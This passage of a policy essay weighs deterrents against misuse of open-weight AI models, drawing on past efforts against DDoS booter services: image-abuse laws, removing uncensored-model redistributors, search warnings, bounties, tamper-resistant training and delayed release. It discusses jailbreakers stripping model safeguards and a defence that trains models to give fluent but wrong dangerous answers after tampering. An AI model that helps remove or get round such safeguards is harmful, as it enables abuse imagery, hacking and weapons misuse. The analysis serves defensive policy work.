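| Deterrent | Evidence that it worked | How long the effect lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Taking down many booters at once | Fairly strong: significant drops in 2018 and 2022, the latter in four sets of records | 6 to 10 weeks, but no clear effect in 2023 |
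| Changing machines and software | Moderate: some viruses died out, but few studies of attackers' responses | Permanent for one technique |
| Closing a forum's booter market | Moderate: a large drop, but one case with other police action around it | 13 weeks |
| Cutting off easy payment | Moderate: records from one booter | Unknown |
| Taking down one booter | Moderate: one clear case | 3 weeks |
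| Search adverts | Weak: a striking result in Britain, then seven mixed ones | 7 or 8 months in Britain |
| Boredom and low status | Weak: interviews and chat messages | Often permanent for the person |
| Arrests and sentences | Weak: drops after some cases and not others | Up to 8 weeks |
| Warning banners | Weak: intruders may have left sooner, or may have been programs | Minutes or hours |
| Home visits, diversion schemes and bug bounties | Very weak: no separate measure of their effect on crime | Unknown |

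If we ranked the deterrents by how long their effects lasted instead, software changes and boredom would come first, followed by the British adverts, and takedowns would fall well down the list. The ranking changes partly because of how researchers measure deterrents. A takedown happens on a known day, so a sudden drop in attacks the following week is easy to spot. A diversion scheme that persuaded one teenager in ten never to start would only slightly slow the growth in attacks, and researchers could easily attribute that to something else.

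## Would those deterrents work on people who misuse open-weight models?

Police could disrupt booters because, to keep running, a booter needs a server, a web address, a way to take payment and customers who can find it. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer needs none of these after the download. Most of the old deterrents can therefore work only while people are publishing or looking for models, or when somebody uses a model against a victim.

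### What the police can see, and what is illegal

Police need a reason to search a private computer, so people who misuse a model on their own computers may stay hidden until a victim complains. The people who publish uncensored models are much easier to find, but most of them are probably breaking no law.

Recent laws on sexual images have narrowed this gap, especially in Britain. New offences took effect there on 6 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Provisions regarding intimate image-related offences in Data (Use and Access) Act*. *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, explains that it is now a crime to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask somebody else to create one. If the members of a board like the one on 4chan were in Britain, these offences would cover both the member who posts a woman's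 photograph and the "wizard" who alters it.

Britain has also banned some of the tools. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, anyone who makes, adapts, possesses or supplies a program designed to create images of child sexual abuse can go to prison for up to five years. Previously, only the images themselves were illegal. The government's factsheet describes offenders who train ordinary image models on abuse images, or on pictures of one particular child, and sell the resulting models. One web page linked to models that imitated 128 named victims.

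The offence targets people who adapt models for this purpose, and the government says it won't criminalise AI developers. Redistributors have a defence if they can prove they didn't know what a model was for and had no reason to suspect it. Proving this might be fairly easy for someone who repackages thousands of models automatically. Hosting sites aren't liable if they didn't know what they were storing and removed it promptly when they found out, which gives them a good reason to act on complaints but less reason to search for such models themselves.

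This offence was not in force when the Act became law in April. The law firm DWF later listed offences involving "image generators" among those that had taken effect, but did not specify which kind. The Act also bans making or supplying "nudification" tools, which produce fake nudes of real people. The Home Office gave police guidance on this in October.

American and European laws do less about private use:

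| Law | What it forbids | Does it cover someone alone at home? |
|---|---|---|
| Britain: fake intimate images | Creating one of an adult without consent, or requesting one | Yes |
| Britain: child abuse image generators | Making, adapting, possessing or supplying one | Yes, once in force |
| Britain: nudification tools | Making, adapting or supplying one | Only if they make or adapt the tool |
| United States: Take It Down Act (2025) | Publishing intimate images, real or fake, without consent | No |
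| European Union: AI Act ban (2026) | Offering AI systems that make such images or child abuse material | No |

James Strahler of Ohio, probably the first person convicted under the American law, had more than 24 AI platforms and over 100 web-based models on his phone, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. He threatened his victims through calls, voicemails and texts, and pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child abuse. 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reports that he received 15 years. His threats made him easy to notice, so his conviction is poor evidence that police can catch people who keep their pictures to themselves.

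Police can struggle even when the pictures are public. Experts told reporters that such cases are increasingly difficult to prosecute, according to Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026). IBTimes UK's *The Law Caught Up With AI Deepfakes* (2026) blames police difficulties in Britain on anonymity, international borders and the difficulty of getting data from platforms. That article concerns images made with Grok, a hosted model whose provider has records. Police wouldn't have such records for images made with an open-weight model.

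The European ban took effect on 2 December 2026. Providers must now have adequate safeguards against making these images, and can face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of annual turnover (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). That afternoon, nine of the ten largest nudification sites were still online (NewsIreland.EU, *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online*, 2026). It was too early to judge the law, but the only site that seemed to have gone was governed by Estonian law, so the ban may mostly affect companies that European regulators can easily reach. Booter operators outside Europe and the United States had felt similarly safe.

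There has been less need for new laws against AI-assisted hacking, because breaking into someone's computer was already a crime. Officials in Russia and Britain still want to do more, though neither of their proposals would make a private user easier to find. In July 2026, Russian investigators drafted amendments that would make the use of AI an aggravating factor in a crime (Antipov, 2026, *ИИ станет отягчающим фактором*). In October, the British government proposed a change that would help it learn how AI-related security incidents happen (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*).

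The history of hacking suggests that longer prison sentences do little to deter people who don't expect to get caught, and people who use a model alone at home have even less reason to expect it than booter customers did. The threat of punishment is more credible for people who want recognition. A boy who makes a fake nude to impress his friends has to show it to them, and any of them could report him, just as people who knew Jaschan reported him to Microsoft.

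Making child abuse images illegal has not stopped AI-made ones from spreading. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that tracks such images online, found more AI-made ones in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. There might have been even more without the law, and some of the increase may come from better searching.

### Removing accounts and leaving copies

Hosting sites can act much faster than courts. Sometime after March 2026, one of the busiest redistributors of uncensored models disappeared from Hugging Face, along with everything it had posted, including 936 repackaged models. 10a Labs reports that copies are still circulating, but doesn't say how many of the models remain available or why the account disappeared.

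Deleting a model from its maker's account doesn't remove the copies other people have posted. Redistributors compress the model into several formats for different kinds of computer and post them under their own accounts. Some copies also end up on Ollama, a separate service that lets people download and run a model with one command. Other people's accounts held about 1,800 copies of one maker's 192 models, so if Hugging Face had deleted all 192, more than nine copies of each would have remained on average.

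It might therefore make more sense to act on the redistributors. Three accounts produced about half of all the copies, whereas more than a thousand people make the originals, so a site could affect much more of the supply by acting on a few redistributors. One of the largest takes requests from the public, so removing it would also interrupt future supply. Like closing the booter market on HackForums, this would inconvenience newcomers but wouldn't stop anyone determined.

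One objection is that other people would take over. There are plenty of smaller redistributors, and 10a Labs attribute the success of the largest to automation and teamwork, which others could imitate. People could also move to another site. The survey didn't cover ModelScope or Gitee, two Chinese sites, or people who host models themselves. Ollama may already matter more than Hugging Face to people who build applications. Of the applications 10a Labs found, 43% mentioned Ollama in their instructions, while 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face.

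Another objection is that deleting an account can harm lawful users, though how much depends heavily on the account. The account that vanished offered mostly uncensored models, while deleting the student's whole account would remove about 70 ordinary models for every uncensored one. A site could delete only the uncensored models, but most people who download those may also be doing nothing wrong.

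The case for acting on large redistributors is reasonable for models adapted to abuse particular people or children, because few lawful users would be harmed. It is much weaker for general uncensored models, because a site that removed them all would inconvenience many novelists and security testers and might delay a malicious user by only a few hours.

### Warnings where people look for models

If the British booter adverts worked, it was probably because they reached people who were just starting to look for booters and because they described the law accurately.

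A similar advert would suit nudification tools, which plenty of people look for. The ten sites in the European study had over 38 million visits in October 2026, more than six million of them from the EU. When someone in Britain searches for such a site, the search engine could show a warning that making a fake nude without consent is a crime. A boy who thinks of it as a prank might well reconsider. Someone who has been making them for a year presumably knows already and doesn't need to search.

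An honest warning is harder to write for the page of a general uncensored model, since downloading one is usually legal. The page could list uses that are crimes, but many people would never see it, because programs like Ollama let them download a model without visiting its page. A vague warning that the model is dangerous could attract people who want a dangerous model, and some makers already advertise their models as dangerous.

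Forums could display warnings too, but a regular member telling newcomers not to post pictures of classmates would probably have more influence on those who have come for the company. But this only helps on forums whose members disapprove, and members of the 4chan board were competing to fulfil the requests.

Nobody seems to have tested any of these warnings on people looking for AI models. A test would be fairly easy for nudification sites. Researchers could show the warning in some regions and compare visits from there with visits from similar regions where it wasn't shown, as Moneva and Leukfeldt did with booters.

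### Prizes for breaking a model

People in contests have spent hours getting a model to write a useless sentence, so a legal puzzle would satisfy some jailbreakers. But contests don't appeal to everyone. Pliny, for example, turned down a challenge from Anthropic. People who want erotic stories or a fake nude have no use for a contest.

Bug bounties gave hackers permission to explore systems that would otherwise have been illegal to touch. People who alter a model on their own computer mostly don't need permission. A bounty can give them money and recognition, but they can already get recognition by publishing the altered model. To compete, a developer would have to make reporting a weakness at least as rewarding as publishing the model under their own name.

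Timing also matters more for open-weight models. A provider can fix a flaw in a hosted model for every user, but existing copies of an open-weight model keep the flaw. Bounties on open-weight models would therefore do the most good before the weights are public, with participants attacking the model on the developer's computers.

We don't know whether such contests reduce misuse, just as we don't know whether bug bounties reduce hacking. Participants also practise skills that are equally useful for causing harm.

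### Making models harder to alter

Better security was among the more durable deterrents to hacking, and it doesn't depend on catching or persuading anyone. The equivalent for open-weight models is a safeguard that still works after someone tampers with the weights.

O'Brien and colleagues tried to do this by removing dangerous biology from the training data. Their filter first flagged documents with at least two suspicious terms. One version discarded all of these, about 8% of the main training data. In another, a small AI model checked some of the flagged documents so that harmless ones could stay. The safeguard held up against thousands of steps of retraining. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training, and the models were no worse at unrelated tasks.

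Filtering has to happen before training, though, so it can't help with models people already have. It also suits some subjects much better than others. A developer can leave out texts about dangerous viruses without affecting most users. It could hardly leave out everything useful for fraud, because a model that can write a persuasive letter can also write a fraudulent one. Hacking material is similarly hard to filter out, since programmers need to understand a security flaw to fix it.

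A stranger approach is to let the tampering succeed but spoil the result. In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) trained models to behave normally until somebody removed their safeguards, and then to give fluent but wrong answers to dangerous questions about subjects such as chemistry and biology. Seven of the eight models he tested met the criteria he had set in advance. After tampering, between 51% and 90% of their answers to dangerous requests contained an error serious enough to make the procedure fail. That was 27 to 84 percentage points more than for tampered models without the defence.

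The wrong answers look just like the right ones, and in chemistry or biology, telling them apart could take weeks and cost a lot of money. But persistent attackers could still recover some correct answers. The researchers' attack produced a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the prompts on one model, and for considerably more on some others. On the first model, an attacker who could reliably check the answers would have got a correct procedure for about 42% of prompts. The defence is also useless if the developer has already published an unprotected version, and it does nothing against jailbreaking.

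A curious person who follows a false recipe might also cause an accident that they would have avoided with the correct one. Russinovich acknowledges that nobody has yet worked out how to make sure the false answers fail safely. This hardly matters for people who would never act on the answer, but an overconfident experimenter might try it.

Several defences against tampering have failed in tests, including every one that O'Brien and colleagues tried against attackers who combined methods. Developers should probably treat these defences as ways to make misuse slower and more expensive, and be careful about releasing a model that would be dangerous without them.

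### Does a harder barrier attract people?

A stronger safeguard could make a model more appealing to someone as defiant as Pliny. But such people are probably a minority, since the number of makers rose sharply when removing safeguards became easier. Hughes and colleagues also found signs that safeguards on hosted models were holding beginners back.

With open weights, however, a few undeterred people may be enough to make a model without safeguards available to everyone. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 1,000 people want to remove a model's safeguards, and better safeguards deter 990 of them. If each of the remaining ten independently has a one in five chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. That person can then publish the modified model for the other 990 to use. On a hosted model, the ten would have to keep finding new jailbreaks as the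 provider fixed the old ones.

A barrier's average effect on curious people matters less than its effect on the few most skilled. Delaying those few by six months could still be valuable. But if getting past the barrier makes them famous, the developer may have helped give them a reason to try.

Filtering and false answers have an advantage here because they give people little to defy. A refusal shows users that there is something to get past. A model that doesn't know the answer gives them less reason to try, and someone who gets a confident false answer may think they have succeeded and stop trying. People would eventually hear about the trick, and some would enjoy trying to beat it. But most hobbyists only want a model that doesn't refuse, and these methods would give them one.

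### Should developers delay releasing the weights?

If most deterrents stop working after the download, the developer's most important decision is when to allow it.

One argument for releasing weights immediately is that many people benefit. Almost no one can afford to train a powerful model, but open weights let researchers, small companies and ordinary people use one without depending on a handful of firms. O'Brien and colleagues list transparency, research and spreading power more widely among the advantages. Open weights also help safety research. Russinovich, who works for Microsoft, could test his defence on eight models built by other companies because their weights were public. A hospital can run a model without sending patients' records to anyone, and a small software company can look for flaws in its own code.

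Supporters of open release can also point out that holding back one model may achieve very little, because a malicious person will use a similar one if it is already available. The boy in Japan and the amateur in Ethiopia used hosted models, so they didn't need open weights. Delaying a release would then certainly disadvantage many lawful users in order to slightly hinder a few criminals.

The case for delay is that a developer can always publish a model later but can never take it back once it is published. If the developer holds back a model that turns out to be fairly harmless, users lose a few months of access, whereas if it publishes one that turns out to be dangerous, it may be able to do nothing except warn people. This argument doesn't assume that hobbyists mean harm, since well-meaning users can also make worse mistakes with a stronger model.

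Delay also gives defenders time, which matters most for hacking. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that progress in the best models changes the risks for every organisation. If defenders get a powerful model several months before everyone else, they can use it to find and fix flaws that attackers would otherwise find with it. Z.ai did something similar by letting vetted security partners try GLM-5.3 before releasing the weights.

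The argument works only if defenders use the time. Many organisations are slow to install a fix even when one exists, as the Sasser worm showed. If the same computers are still unprotected when the delay ends, it has mostly postponed the harm. Delay also works better if rival developers wait too. Otherwise, the most cautious company loses its users to the least cautious one, and attackers get an equivalent model anyway.

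The decision to delay a release should therefore depend more on what other open-weight models can already do than on how dangerous the new model looks on its own. Delay is hard to justify for a model about as capable as the ones people already have, but much easier to justify for the first open-weight model that can do something seriously harmful, particularly in hacking. Waiting a few months would be a small drawback if defenders had the model during that time. A delay would not reduce fake nudes, since the people who make them already have the models they need.
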